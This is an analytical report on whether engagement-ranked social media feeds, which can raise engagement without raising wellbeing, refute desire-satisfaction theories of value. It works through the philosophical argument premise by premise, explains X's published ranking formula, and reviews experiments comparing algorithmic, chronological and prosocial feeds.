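# Does the gap between engagement and wellbeing refute attraction-based theories of value?

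## What attraction-based theories claim and how feeds measure attraction

An attraction-based theory of value holds that something is good because of an attitude of being drawn to it, such as desiring, liking or endorsing it. The best-known example is the desire-satisfaction theory of wellbeing, on which a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the desires of the person living it. An early version appears in Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles argues against Socrates that anyone who wants to truly live should let his desires grow as large as they can and satisfy all of them. The theory had few committed defenders until the twentieth century, when many economists and philosophers adopted it, and it is now one of the leading accounts of wellbeing.

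Social media and video feeds look like a large practical test of that idea. They rank posts by engagement, meaning recorded behavior such as clicks, watch time, replies and session length, so people get more of what they have clicked on and lingered over. Yet people often do not feel better for it, and many regret the time they spent. In this report, "the gap" refers to cases in which more engagement comes with no more wellbeing, or with less, whether wellbeing is measured on a scale or judged by the person. The gap may count against attraction-based theories, or clicks and minutes may record the wrong kind of attraction.

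### The simple theory and its rivals

Suppose a woman wants her football team to win tonight, and it does. On the simple desire-satisfaction theory, the win is good for her because she wanted it. The same result would have done nothing for her if she hadn't cared about football. According to Chris Heathwood's survey of the view, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016), most defenders hold that satisfying a stronger desire brings a greater benefit. Heathwood also notes that the standard form of the theory requires only that the wanted thing happen. The woman therefore benefits even if she fell asleep at half-time and hasn't heard the score. "Satisfaction" here means that what she wanted has happened, whether or not she feels content.

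Defenders disagree about how to judge a whole life by a person's desires. Some add up every satisfied desire and subtract every frustrated one. Others count as best the life that she most wants to lead overall. The results can differ, because a person may prefer a life with fewer satisfied desires. Someone who gets a hundred small things she wants in an evening does well by the first method, but may do badly by the second if the evening is part of a kind of life she would not choose.

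Many defenders also count only desires for things for their own sake. Heathwood's example is a woman who wants snow in the mountains solely because she has a ski trip planned. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel the trip, and it seems odd to claim that the snow did her any good. (He is not sure that the restriction is right. A father who longs to see top grades on his son's report card seems to benefit when they arrive, even if he wants them only as a means to something else.)

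All of this concerns what is good *for* someone, which is a different subject from what is good in general. When the woman's team wins, the result is good for her and bad for the other side's supporters, and the world may or may not be better for it. Early writers did not always distinguish the two. Hobbes wrote that people call good whatever they desire, and that there is "nothing simply or absolutely so". Heathwood reads him as describing wellbeing, because he seems to reject the notion of value in general. Spinoza's similar remark, that we judge a thing good because we desire it, could be about either. Some philosophers think that the two kinds of goodness are closely connected. In Christine Korsgaard's statement of an argument by Thomas Nagel, if it is good for me to have something, then we must also regard it as good absolutely that I should have it. Someone can accept a desire theory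 of wellbeing without accepting this further claim. The evidence about feeds bears most directly on wellbeing, because it concerns how people's own lives go when they get more of what draws them in.

A claim about what *makes* something good also differs from a claim about what is *evidence* that it is good. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He wanted a scientific measure, so he proposed measuring those states indirectly, using money to gauge people's desires and aversions. For Pigou, then, people's desires are evidence of their welfare but not part of it. Later economists kept only the desires. John Harsanyi wrote in 1977 that the ultimate criterion of what is good or bad for an individual can only be that individual's own wants and preferences. This claim is constitutive, meaning that the benefit consists in satisfying the preference.

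A preference that is only a sign of value can sometimes be wrong and still be worth consulting, as a weather forecast is. The constitutive claim does not allow for such failures, because on Harsanyi's view there is nothing further for the preference to be a sign of. Attraction-based theories, in the sense relevant here, make the constitutive claim.

Its main rivals are hedonism, which holds that wellbeing consists in pleasure or enjoyment, and objective-list theories, which hold that certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they are drawn to them. Hedonism is the closer of the two. Some philosophers hold that an experience is pleasant if and only if the person having it wants to be having it, and Heathwood notes that if they are right, hedonism may turn out to be a desire theory.

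### Why people hold such theories

The argument that philosophers cite most often comes from two sentences by Peter Railton (1986), in *Facts and Values*. Anything that is valuable in itself for a person, he wrote, has to be linked somehow to what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", supposing the person to be rational and aware. A conception of someone's good that could fail in any such way to engage him would be "intolerably alienated". This is the resonance constraint: what is good for a person must be able to attract or engage that person in some way. ("Engage" has its ordinary meaning here. Railton had in mind a person who finds something compelling, which is a different matter from the recorded behavior that platforms call engagement.)

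James Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, illustrates the appeal of this idea with a woman called Ann. Her job is tedious and meaningless to her, her family is manipulative, and her religion only shames her. An adviser who insisted that these things were nonetheless good for Ann in themselves would seem to be describing what is good for somebody else. The desire-satisfaction theory can explain why, since Ann doesn't want any of them.

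How much the constraint supports depends on how strictly one reads it. On Dale Dorsey's strict version, which Fanciullo discusses, a thing is good for someone only if that person takes the right sort of valuing attitude toward that very thing. Fanciullo objects that infants, cats and dogs probably cannot value anything, yet things are plainly good for them. He also imagines a person who spends a lifetime eating, dancing and playing with enjoyment but never happens to value the enjoyment. The strict version implies that this life contains no more wellbeing than one spent staring blankly at a wall, which he finds hard to believe. His own version requires only some positive feeling in connection with the good, and he argues that hedonists and objective-list theorists should accept it too.

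So the resonance constraint is weaker than any attraction-based theory. It states a necessary condition, that something can be good for a person only if that person could be drawn to it. The desire-satisfaction theory adds a sufficient condition, that getting what one desires is always good for one to some degree. A person could accept the first and reject the second. Railton's remark is plausible almost entirely because of cases like Ann's, where attraction is missing, and these differ from cases where attraction is plentiful and the benefit is in doubt.

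A second reason for holding such theories is that they fit naturalism, the view that everything that exists can in principle be studied scientifically. It is hard to see where goodness would be in such a world, but desires are ordinary psychological states. A naturalist can therefore propose that *being good for someone* just is *being something that person desires*, which would make facts about wellbeing facts about psychology. Philosophers sometimes think objective lists are harder to accommodate, since their defenders must explain why something like friendship is on the list. Heathwood suggests that the fit with naturalism may be part of what draws economists to the theory.

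Desire theories also allow for differences between people. If one person is happiest on a mountain and another in a library, a desire theory can count each as good for the person it suits, without ranking the two. Harsanyi called this principle "preference autonomy". The theory also explains why friendship and knowledge look like universal goods, since nearly everybody wants them. If someone had no interest in either, it is at least as plausible that friendship and knowledge would do them no good as that they would. But the same tolerance makes the simple theory harder to accept in John Rawls's example of a talented man whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in park squares. The theory implies that the counting is as good for him as anything else he might want as much.

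### How a feed scores a post

The basic rule of social media ranking is that platforms choose for each user the items that user is most likely to click on, reply to, repost and so on (Cunningham, *Ranking by engagement*, 2023). X, formerly Twitter, is the most detailed public example. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, it became the first major social media platform to publish its formula for engagement in 2023. It has published a good deal more since.

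The documentation that X (2026) released in May describes the process. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. It removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A machine-learning model then takes the user's history of likes, replies and shares and predicts, for every remaining post, how probable each of a list of actions is. The list includes liking, replying, clicking, watching the video and dwelling on the post, and also unwelcome actions such as muting or reporting the author. A weighted sum turns the predictions into one number:

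Score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of one action, and the weight sets how much that action matters. Unwelcome actions have negative weights. The highest-scoring posts go into the feed, after some adjustments for variety.

X published the weights themselves in August 2026, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. One developer's reading of that code, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234, and each predicted second of viewing added 0.004. (The figures move. By December a like stood at 0.708, according to Mick, in *X AI Algorithm Update*.)

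This example applies the August weights to invented probabilities. Suppose a user follows a museum and a newspaper columnist, and each has just posted. For the museum's photograph, the model predicts a 10% chance of a like, a 0.2% chance of a reply and ten seconds of viewing, so the photograph scores 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.10. For the columnist's provocative claim, it predicts a 2% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and 25 seconds of viewing, so the claim scores 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.31. A one-in-two-thousand chance that the user reports the columnist would lower the claim's score by about 0.12, to about 0.19, which is still well above the photograph's. The formula has no term for why the user would reply, so the score is the same whether the reason is delight or anger.

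Feeds increasingly factor in how long people spend on a post. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, outlined models meant to predict viewing time more accurately and to find posts that people will read to the end, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*. Video platforms have long used watch time as a central measure.

### From watching to wanting to wellbeing

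Inferring what is good for users from these numbers requires an assumption from economics called revealed preference. In the form relevant here, it holds that what people choose shows what they prefer, and so what is better for them. Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), in *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, argue that engagement metrics bring this idea into platform design, usually without anyone stating it. In their example, the time a user spends watching YouTube videos is treated as the time she wants to spend watching them, which is then treated as what is best for her.

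That reasoning has two steps. The first uses behavior as evidence of preference, much as Pigou used money as evidence. The second goes from preference to wellbeing, and this is the step a desire-satisfaction theorist defends. The theory itself doesn't guarantee that a log of clicks accurately records what somebody desires.

Platforms have sometimes taken the first step explicitly. Facebook's *News feed ranking* (2021) describes liking, sharing, commenting and watching videos as ways people "express their preferences". Facebook (2021) explained to engineers that it also set the weights using surveys in which people said which actions were more meaningful and worth their time. These surveys measure stated preference, which is what people say they want when asked. Critics object to the first step in particular. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, points out in Stanford HAI's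 *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms misread all of this engagement as a desire for more.

A company can also rank by engagement for commercial reasons, without believing either step. Cunningham explains that platforms value engagement as a way to retain users, who keep coming back for longer with engagement-ranked feeds than with chronological ones. The assumption becomes necessary when someone claims that the feed is good for its users, or treats its effects as evidence about what attraction is worth.

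### Five minutes that became ninety

A woman opens a video app at ten in the evening, meaning to stay for five minutes, and watches until half past eleven. The platform records ninety minutes of watch time, some likes and perhaps a clip sent to a friend. By the standard of revealed preference, the session was a success, because she kept watching when she could have stopped at any time.

The record is good evidence of a long run of momentary wanting, which is the pull toward something at the moment of choice. Cues such as the opening second of the next clip can trigger this pull, and it need not bring any pleasure. But a defender of an attraction-based theory need not hold that momentary wanting is the attraction that makes things good. There are at least four other candidates, and the same ninety minutes could satisfy some but not others.

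One is genuine attraction, Heathwood's (2019) term in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* for finding something appealing rather than merely being disposed to pursue it. The woman may have felt some enthusiasm for each new clip, or she may have kept scrolling even though nothing on the screen appealed to her much.

Liking is the pleasure or other positive response a person has to something while experiencing it. If she watches clips for ninety minutes and laughs for most of that time, she likes what she is watching. She might instead feel a strong pull toward each next clip but find nearly all of them flat once they play.

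Her informed desire is what she would want if she knew and vividly understood the relevant facts. At ten o'clock she did not know that she would stay until half past eleven, what the clips would be like, or how tired she would be at work the next day. If she had understood all of that, she might have left the phone in the kitchen, or she might have chosen to watch anyway.

Reflective endorsement is approving of one's own want, or wanting to have it. Lying awake at midnight, the woman may wish she didn't always want another clip, even if she enjoyed every one. A nurse just off a hard shift could watch the same clips for the same ninety minutes and fully approve of wanting to do nothing else.

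## The argument from the gap, premise by premise

A critic could take evenings like this woman's, repeated across a great many users, as evidence that attraction-based theories are false. The desire-satisfaction theory is the natural target, because it makes the most definite claim about what happens when people get what attracts them. In its strongest version the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

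1. If the desire-satisfaction theory is true, giving people more of what attracts them makes them better off.
2. Engagement tracks what attracts people and how strongly it attracts them.
3. Feeds ranked by engagement give people more of what they engage with.
4. People who get these feeds are not better off for it.
5. Therefore, the desire-satisfaction theory is false.

The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Premises 2 and 3 together imply that the feeds give people more of what attracts them. If the theory were true, premise 1 would then imply that the feeds make people better off. Premise 4 contradicts this, so the theory can't be true.

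Philosophers have long made arguments of this form, usually about single cases. Heathwood (2005) collects several in *The Problem of Defective Desires*. In one, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river, unaware that it is polluted. In another, a late-night infomercial leaves a viewer longing for a vacuum-powered haircutting machine. In each case, the objector claims that satisfying the desire does the person no good, although the theory implies that it must. Heathwood points out that such an argument succeeds only if its premises are "univocal", meaning that each word keeps the same meaning throughout. Here the words that could change meaning are "attracts", in premises 1 and 2, and "better off", in premises 1 and 4. The argument fails if, for example, "attracts" refers to a person's enthusiasm in premise 1 and to her clicks in premise 2.

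### If choosing makes it good

The theory that identifies a person's good with what she chooses is fully vulnerable to the argument. Premise 1 just states that theory, and premise 2 is then true almost by definition, because watching another clip is a choice.

Orthodox welfare economics, which relies on revealed preference, comes close to it. Thoma (2020) notes that deriving preferences from choices has the merit of humility, since economists don't have to guess what is in other people's interests. But behavioral economists have shown that people choose differently in different contexts. A woman might set a one-hour limit on a video app at breakfast and dismiss it at eleven that night. Both are choices, and the view gives no obvious reason to favor the later one. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) argue that researchers who study recommender systems, the software that picks what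 users see, have never worked out how preference, choice and welfare are related, and that they rely on economic theories that later work in philosophy and the behavioral sciences has contradicted.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, plainly stated the everyday version in February 2026, while testifying before a Los Angeles jury in a lawsuit that accuses the company of designing Instagram to addict children. According to WSFL's *Mark Zuckerberg quizzed on kids' Instagram use in social media trial*, he called it a "basic assumption" that people will use something more if it is valuable, because it is useful to them. Concluding that a feed is good for people because they use it a lot requires the converse, that something is valuable if people use it more, but things other than value can also increase use. When the plaintiff's lawyer asked whether people tend to use something more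 if it's addictive, Zuckerberg said he wasn't sure what to say to that and didn't think it applied. According to WSKG's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026), he later came closer to the converse when he asked why people would keep using a product if they felt they weren't having a good experience.

Premise 3, that the feeds give people more of what they engage with, is the least controversial of the four. Platforms build them to do so. In a deposition that WSOC-TV's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg says in deposition that he resisted censoring platforms* covered, Zuckerberg said that time spent was one of the company's major engagement goals until about 2017. He told the Los Angeles jury that Instagram now focuses on "utility and value". The plaintiff's lawyer answered with an internal document from 2022 that projected a rise in average time on the app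 from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to Duffy, Delouya and Miracle (2026), in *Takeaways*. (Zuckerberg's response was that these were expectations and not goals.)

Researchers can also measure how much engagement a recommender adds without judging whether the extra engagement is good for people. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) does this for Netflix by comparing the company's current system with other reasonable ways of recommending shows. The paper makes no precise claim about consumer welfare because different mechanisms, with different implications for welfare, could produce the same choices.

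So somebody who identifies a person's good with her choices can deny only premise 4. They can do this consistently if they refuse to count any measure of welfare that doesn't come from choices. Personalization can look very good by choice-based measures. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues estimated the consumer surplus from personalized rankings. Consumer surplus is roughly the difference between what goods are worth to buyers, judging by their choices, and what buyers pay. Personalized rankings produced substantial gains over showing everyone the same bestsellers, though some people gained much more than others. But if choices are the only evidence that counts, a person who sleeps badly, feels worse and wishes she had stopped watching was still better off for watching, simply because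 she watched. Few people would accept that, and the argument from the gap is most convincing here.

### What else the woman wanted

Most desire-satisfaction theorists don't equate what is good for a person with what she chooses. They have good reason to reject premise 1 as it stands, because a person has many desires at once and satisfying one can frustrate others.

The following table applies the adding-up version of the theory to the woman with the video app. The numbers are invented, and each desire counts at its full strength, as a plus if satisfied and a minus if frustrated. Her pull toward the clips has a strength of 3 in each ten-minute period. If she watches for ninety minutes, she satisfies it nine times. If she leaves the phone in the kitchen, the pull bothers her for twenty minutes and then fades.

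| What she wants | If she watches | If she leaves the phone in the kitchen |
|---|---:|---:|
| To see the next clip | +27 | −6 |
| Not to feel exhausted the next day | −20 | +20 |
| To go running with a friend before work | −15 | +15 |
| Total | −8 | +29 |

Every clip adds to her total, as the theory requires, but she ends up 37 points below where she would have been without the app. This example illustrates the opportunity-cost reply. An hour of scrolling uses up time and energy that the person wanted for sleep, work or friends, so it can lower the total even though it satisfies a desire at every moment.

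The reply depends on a distinction between what is good in itself and what is good all things considered. Drinking from the polluted river is good in itself for the thirsty man because it quenches his thirst, but it is bad for him all things considered because he spends the next few days ill and unable to do much that he wants to do. Heathwood argues that this case supports the theory because the theory gets both verdicts right. The theory implies only that each satisfaction is good in itself, whereas premise 1 concerns whether people end up better off.

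Someone who identifies a person's good with what she chooses can't give this reply. On that view, the woman has already weighed sleep against clips, and by watching she showed that she preferred the clips. A theorist who adds up satisfactions can disagree, because what a person most prefers at the moment may still leave her with less satisfaction overall. Heathwood uses the same point to explain how a desire theory can allow for self-sacrifice, since someone can knowingly bring about the outcome she most wants and get less of what she wants as a result.

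Other theorists count only global desires, which are desires about one's whole life or about some part of it considered as a whole. Derek Parfit introduced this version of the theory in response to a case of addiction. This version makes premise 1 even harder to defend, because wanting to see the next clip is not a desire about one's life, so satisfying it contributes nothing in itself to wellbeing.

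A critic can repair premise 1 by adding "other things being equal", but premise 4 then needs the same addition. The critic would have to show that people are no better off for using the feed even when it doesn't keep them from anything else they want. That claim is much narrower than what most people mean when they complain about their screen time, and harder to establish.

It may still be true of some sessions. Heathwood tests the river case by comparing two short stretches of life, one in which the man drinks and one in which he doesn't, both ending before any illness begins. Nearly everyone would say that the stretch with the drink goes better. We can compare the woman's ninety minutes in the same way with ninety minutes in which she feels no pull toward the app and sits quietly on the sofa, ending both at half past eleven, before she has had time to be tired. If she laughed at most of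 the clips, the stretch with the app probably goes better. If she found nearly all of them flat, it's hard to see what she gained, even though she kept wanting the next one and kept getting it. The opportunity-cost reply doesn't address that kind of session, because the doubt is about the scrolling itself.

### Better off by what measure?

To defend premise 4, the critic also needs a way to tell that people are not better off. The usual measures either rely on a rival theory of wellbeing or record another attitude that an attraction-based theorist can count.

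Suppose that researchers measure mood, for example by asking people to divide the previous day into episodes and report how they felt in each. If people with a certain feed report feeling worse, a hedonist can conclude directly that they are worse off, but a desire theorist can't. A critic who infers low wellbeing directly from low mood has therefore assumed hedonism, and can't use the result to refute a competing theory.

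Life satisfaction looks more neutral. In the standard survey question, people rate how satisfied they are with their lives overall from 0 to 10, by whatever standards they like. Economists and policymakers increasingly treat the answers as the best measure of wellbeing. But Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that the view behind this practice, on which wellbeing consists in a person's overall judgment of her life, is really a desire theory, specifically the one that counts only global desires. He asks how else anyone could judge her life as a whole than by comparing how it is going with how she wants it to go. On both views, the person herself also has the final say about what makes her life go well.

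If Plant is right, a study that finds more engagement and lower life satisfaction has compared a person's attraction to what is on the screen with her attraction to a certain kind of life. A desire theorist who counts global desires would expect the two to diverge sometimes.

Plant offers this as a challenge to anyone who thinks the two views differ, not as proof that they don't. In an earlier working paper, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, he goes further and calls the views "extensionally equivalent", meaning that they give the same verdict in every case. He also suggests there that local desires, such as wanting another clip, are mere dispositions to act, while global desires are what people truly want. This would help defenders of desire theories, but it seems too simple. Someone who wants a swim on a hot afternoon may find the water very appealing without having any view about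 the place of swimming in her life.

Daniel Haybron, a philosopher who works on happiness, rejects the identification of life satisfaction with preference satisfaction. He argues that life satisfaction is an attitude, roughly that of thinking you are getting what you want, whereas a preference is satisfied only if you actually get it. Plant replies that each theory can take either form. Heathwood has defended a desire theory on which it is enough to believe that you are getting what you want, and L. W. Sumner, the best-known defender of life satisfaction, denies that a person is doing well if she is satisfied only because someone has deceived her.

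It is harder to answer Haybron's point that a person can be satisfied with a life she thinks is going badly, because she feels that things could be worse. Her survey answer would then show what she will put up with, which may be quite different from how she wants her life to go. Plant responds that people readily give answers across the whole scale, and that these answers predict behaviour such as leaving a job. This shows that the scores carry information about people's lives, but not whether that information is about their desires.

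The dilemma can still hold without the full identification. Some attraction-based theories hold that endorsing something makes it good, and being satisfied with one's life is at least close to endorsing it, even if it isn't a desire. So a low score still indicates an unfavorable attitude toward one's life, and an attraction-based theorist can count that attitude among those that matter.

She may not want to rely on it alone, though. Plant's larger aim is to show that wellbeing can't consist in a person's judgment of their life. He imagines someone who decides one day that all that matters is having studied philosophy, which they have done, and the next day that all that matters is being King of England, which they are not. On the life satisfaction theory, this person goes from the best possible life to the worst overnight, though only their opinion has changed. If the life satisfaction theory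 is the same as the global desire theory, the objection applies to both.

Regret and stated preference raise the same problem for the critic more directly. Someone who regrets an evening wishes they had spent it differently, and someone who tells a researcher they would like fewer angry posts is expressing a desire about their feed. When either conflicts with engagement, one want conflicts with another. Some desire theorists would give the regret a good deal of weight. Heathwood considers a man who has planned for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, comes to hate the idea as the day approaches, stays at home and then regrets it for years. Heathwood suggests that perhaps it was in the man's interest to make himself jump, for the sake of the desires he would later have about that day.

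### What the critic can say in reply

The critic can hold that low mood is bad for people without being a hedonist. We can safely assume that most people want to feel well for its own sake, so low mood frustrates one of their desires and reduces their wellbeing on the desire theory too. Mood and desire are even more closely connected if pleasure consists in wanting the experience one is having.

Researchers can also arguably use the ordinary scales without first settling what wellbeing is. Plant quotes Haybron's observation that philosophical theories broadly agree about which lives go better and which go worse, so a reliable indicator on one theory may be useful on another. If people who got more of an engagement-ranked feed felt worse, rated their lives lower and regretted the time, it would be stubborn to insist that they might be better off in some way these measures missed.

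Both replies make premise 4 easier to accept, but for reasons that a desire theorist can use. If low mood matters because people want to feel well, a desire theorist can agree that the feed left them worse off and explain that it satisfied some desires but frustrated stronger or longer-lasting ones. Low mood alone also doesn't determine a person's overall wellbeing. In a working paper, Plant describes a struggling artist who is poor, rejected and miserable, but sure that painting makes for a better life than accountancy would. A desire theorist can agree with the artist, since mood is only one of the things people care about.

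The critic would probably do better to argue without scales, since counterexamples in philosophy seldom depend on them. For example, people can find it odd that counting blades of grass could be the best life for somebody without using a wellbeing survey.

Suppose a man spends an evening on a feed when there is nothing else he wants to do. His mood stays level, and he doesn't regret the evening or form any opinion about it. He feels a strong pull toward each new clip, and each time he gets to watch it. Many people would say the evening was no better for him than one spent looking out of the window with no pull toward anything. They can say this without assuming hedonism or consulting his view of his life as a whole. The dilemma about measurement doesn't affect this judgment, and neither does the opportunity-cost reply, since the man gave up nothing he wanted.

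The judgment depends on what the pull was like. If the man found the clips appealing and was pleased to see each one arrive, it is quite plausible that the evening did him some good. If he merely kept swiping, the evening looks empty, but it is doubtful that the clips attracted him in any sense that a desire theorist has to count. Heathwood distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, a difference that an activity log would not show.

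### What a log of clicks can establish

Premise 2 claims that engagement shows both what attracts people and how strongly. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, gives a reason to doubt the first claim. A user who watches one video and ignores another may prefer the first, or she may have no preference and have watched it only because it was eye-catching. A system that considers only behavior can't tell which. Brown compares it to an observer who sees someone light a cigarette and can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

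The claim about strength is even more doubtful, because the company chooses the weights in its ranking formula, and they don't measure how intensely anyone wants anything. X gave a reply ten times the weight of a like, but that doesn't show that people are ten times as attracted to the posts they reply to as to the posts they like.

Engagement also covers only what a platform offers. Even a perfect record of the woman's attraction to each clip would contain nothing about how much she wanted to be asleep, or to go running in the morning.

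Behavior is still some evidence of attraction. People do click on things because they want to see them, and a feed that nobody enjoyed would probably lose its users eventually. But the argument succeeds only if engagement tracks attraction in the cases that make up the gap, where people watch more and seem to get nothing from it. In those cases it is most natural to suspect that they were not much attracted to what they watched. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 2.

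## What the experiments found

Premise 4, that people with engagement-ranked feeds are not better off for them, needs a comparison. Researchers have compared these feeds with the same app showing the newest posts first, the same app with some other ranking, and no app at all. The first two comparisons show the effect of the ranking, but the last shows the effect of using the platform at all, including contact with friends, news, advertising and lost hours, most of which would be there whatever order the posts came in.

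The gap includes people who gain nothing from the extra engagement and people who end up worse off, but showing harm takes more evidence than showing no benefit.

Researchers mostly report these results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 SD moves a person from the middle of a group to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.3 SD to about the 62nd. A statistically significant effect is one so large that chance alone would rarely produce it.

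### Angrier, and slightly happier

In February 2023, Twitter users could choose between a feed ranked by engagement and a chronological one. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the two in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of 806 users in the United States. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement feed and hid them from view. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then read both sets in one shuffled list and reported how angry, sad, anxious and happy each tweet made them, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

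The audit therefore measured momentary feelings and stated preference, but didn't ask participants to rate their week or their life. The table shows the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anger that authors expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that readers felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Readers wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

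Anger rose most, but every other feeling on the questionnaire also rose: happiness and anxiety by 0.12 SD each, and sadness by 0.09 SD. Milli and colleagues had predicted that people would feel happier and less angry, because platforms test which algorithms keep users coming back, and the researchers assumed that pleasant feelings would do that best. This was the only one of their five main predictions that failed.

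The readers' preferences are harder to fit into a story about harm. On the whole, people wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly *more* than the newest ones. A difference of 0.06 SD is tiny, but it is in the direction that a defender of engagement ranking would predict. Political tweets went the other way. Twitter's internal tests had already found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so a feed that succeeded by the company's measure was also choosing political tweets that its users valued less than the ones they would have seen in date order. (When the researchers re-ranked the same tweets by what readers said they wanted, anger fell and happiness rose.)

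A tweet can make someone angry without making them worse off. They may want to know about an injustice and think anger is the right response to it. But the lower ratings for political tweets suggest that many readers did not see their anger this way.

Comparing these effects with results from other studies also makes them look larger than they are. Milli and colleagues measured them against the spread of responses to tweets in the chronological feed, so 0.27 SD is a difference in how angry a batch of tweets makes people, which is little indication of how angry they are in general. Participants had to read every tweet, while someone scrolling at home can skip most of them. The participants were younger than Twitter users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats. The algorithm also influences the chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that it has shown them.

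### Seven weeks with the algorithm on

Researchers have to keep people on one feed for a while to find out whether any of this affects how their lives go. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, after Twitter had become X. The 4,965 people who finished answered questions about their use of X and their satisfaction with life.

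About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The algorithmic feed was the default, so these people had at some point chosen to switch away from it. When the researchers moved some of them back to it, a combined measure of their self-reported engagement rose by 0.14 SD compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 82% used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed. An index of *low* wellbeing, which the researchers built from the life satisfaction questions, rose by 0.033 SD, a difference that chance could easily produce (P = 0.344).

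This is the gap in its mildest form, with more engagement and no detectable improvement in life satisfaction. It is also about the best evidence there is for premise 4, since the researchers changed only the feed. The feed was strong enough to have some effect, because the group's views on policy and current events shifted about 0.12 SD in a conservative direction over the same seven weeks.

A statistically insignificant result doesn't rule out an effect. The published figures imply that the true change for this group was probably between an improvement of 0.04 SD and a decline of 0.10 SD. The estimate is more precise for the other three-quarters of participants, who began on the algorithmic feed. Moving them off it probably changed their life satisfaction by between +0.03 and -0.05 SD. If the algorithm had been making their lives noticeably worse, seven weeks without it did little to reverse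 this. But their engagement hardly changed either, falling by a statistically insignificant 0.055 SD.

These results are consistent with a desire-satisfaction theory. If an app shows a woman slightly more of what she wants, the theory implies that she benefits slightly. It gives no reason to expect that benefit to show up when she rates her whole life seven weeks later, since her job, family and health also affect her rating. A small harm could go unnoticed for the same reason. The experiment rules out large effects of ranking on life satisfaction, but the theory didn't predict large effects.

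### Rankings built for something else

A chronological feed is a crude alternative because it sorts posts only by age. A critic might reasonably reply that people would be better off with a feed designed to be good for them or for society.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five such feeds, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Their browser extension sent posts from Facebook, Reddit and X to a server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared on the screen. Two feeds moved up posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. A fourth added posts that went against political stereotypes, such as a well-known liberal expressing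 doubts about immigration. The fifth added stories from reliable news outlets. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 adults to one of these feeds or to the platforms' usual rankings, and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 presidential election.

Stray and colleagues measured wellbeing by asking people how often they had felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often their days had been full of things that interested them. These questions measure something closer to mood than to life satisfaction. The researchers found no effect on wellbeing when they took the five rankings together.

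Stray and colleagues also asked whether, in the previous two weeks on the platforms, people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, come across something that affected them badly, or seen content they thought was bad for the world. On an index of these experiences, people with the new rankings did slightly worse than people with the usual ones, by 0.038 SD. The drop was largest with the added news (0.068 SD) and with the posts that challenged stereotypes (0.064 SD). They don't know why, but suggest that bad news is upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that replacing political posts may have removed some from accounts people had chosen to follow.

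Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by about 19 on X. The rise on X counts against the assumption that an engagement-ranked feed must already be showing people whatever keeps them there longest.

Replacing some of the engagement ranking didn't make people feel better, as it should have if that ranking were making them miserable. But the test was limited. Four of the five rankings aimed to reduce hostility between the parties, which the rankings together did by a small amount, and none was designed to make people happier. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and people could take part if as little as 30% of their social media use was on a desktop, so many of them did most of their scrolling on a phone with the ordinary feed. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, although those who dropped out were not noticeably different from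 those who stayed. The worse reports are still a warning for critics of engagement, because a designer who stops ranking by clicks has to rank by something else, and people may like the result less.

Another team was more successful on Bluesky, where users can install feeds built by outsiders. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that William Brady of the university's Kellogg School of Management and his colleagues recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans for eight weeks around the same election. They randomly gave each person an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological feed, or one that reduced the influence of the most extreme users. Because they built all three, they knew exactly how each one worked, which is rarely true in studies of X or Facebook.

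After the election, people with the less extreme feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than those with the engagement-ranked feed did. Northwestern reports the direction of this difference but not its size, and Bluesky's users lean left. Enjoyment of a platform is also narrower than wellbeing, and is closest to liking.

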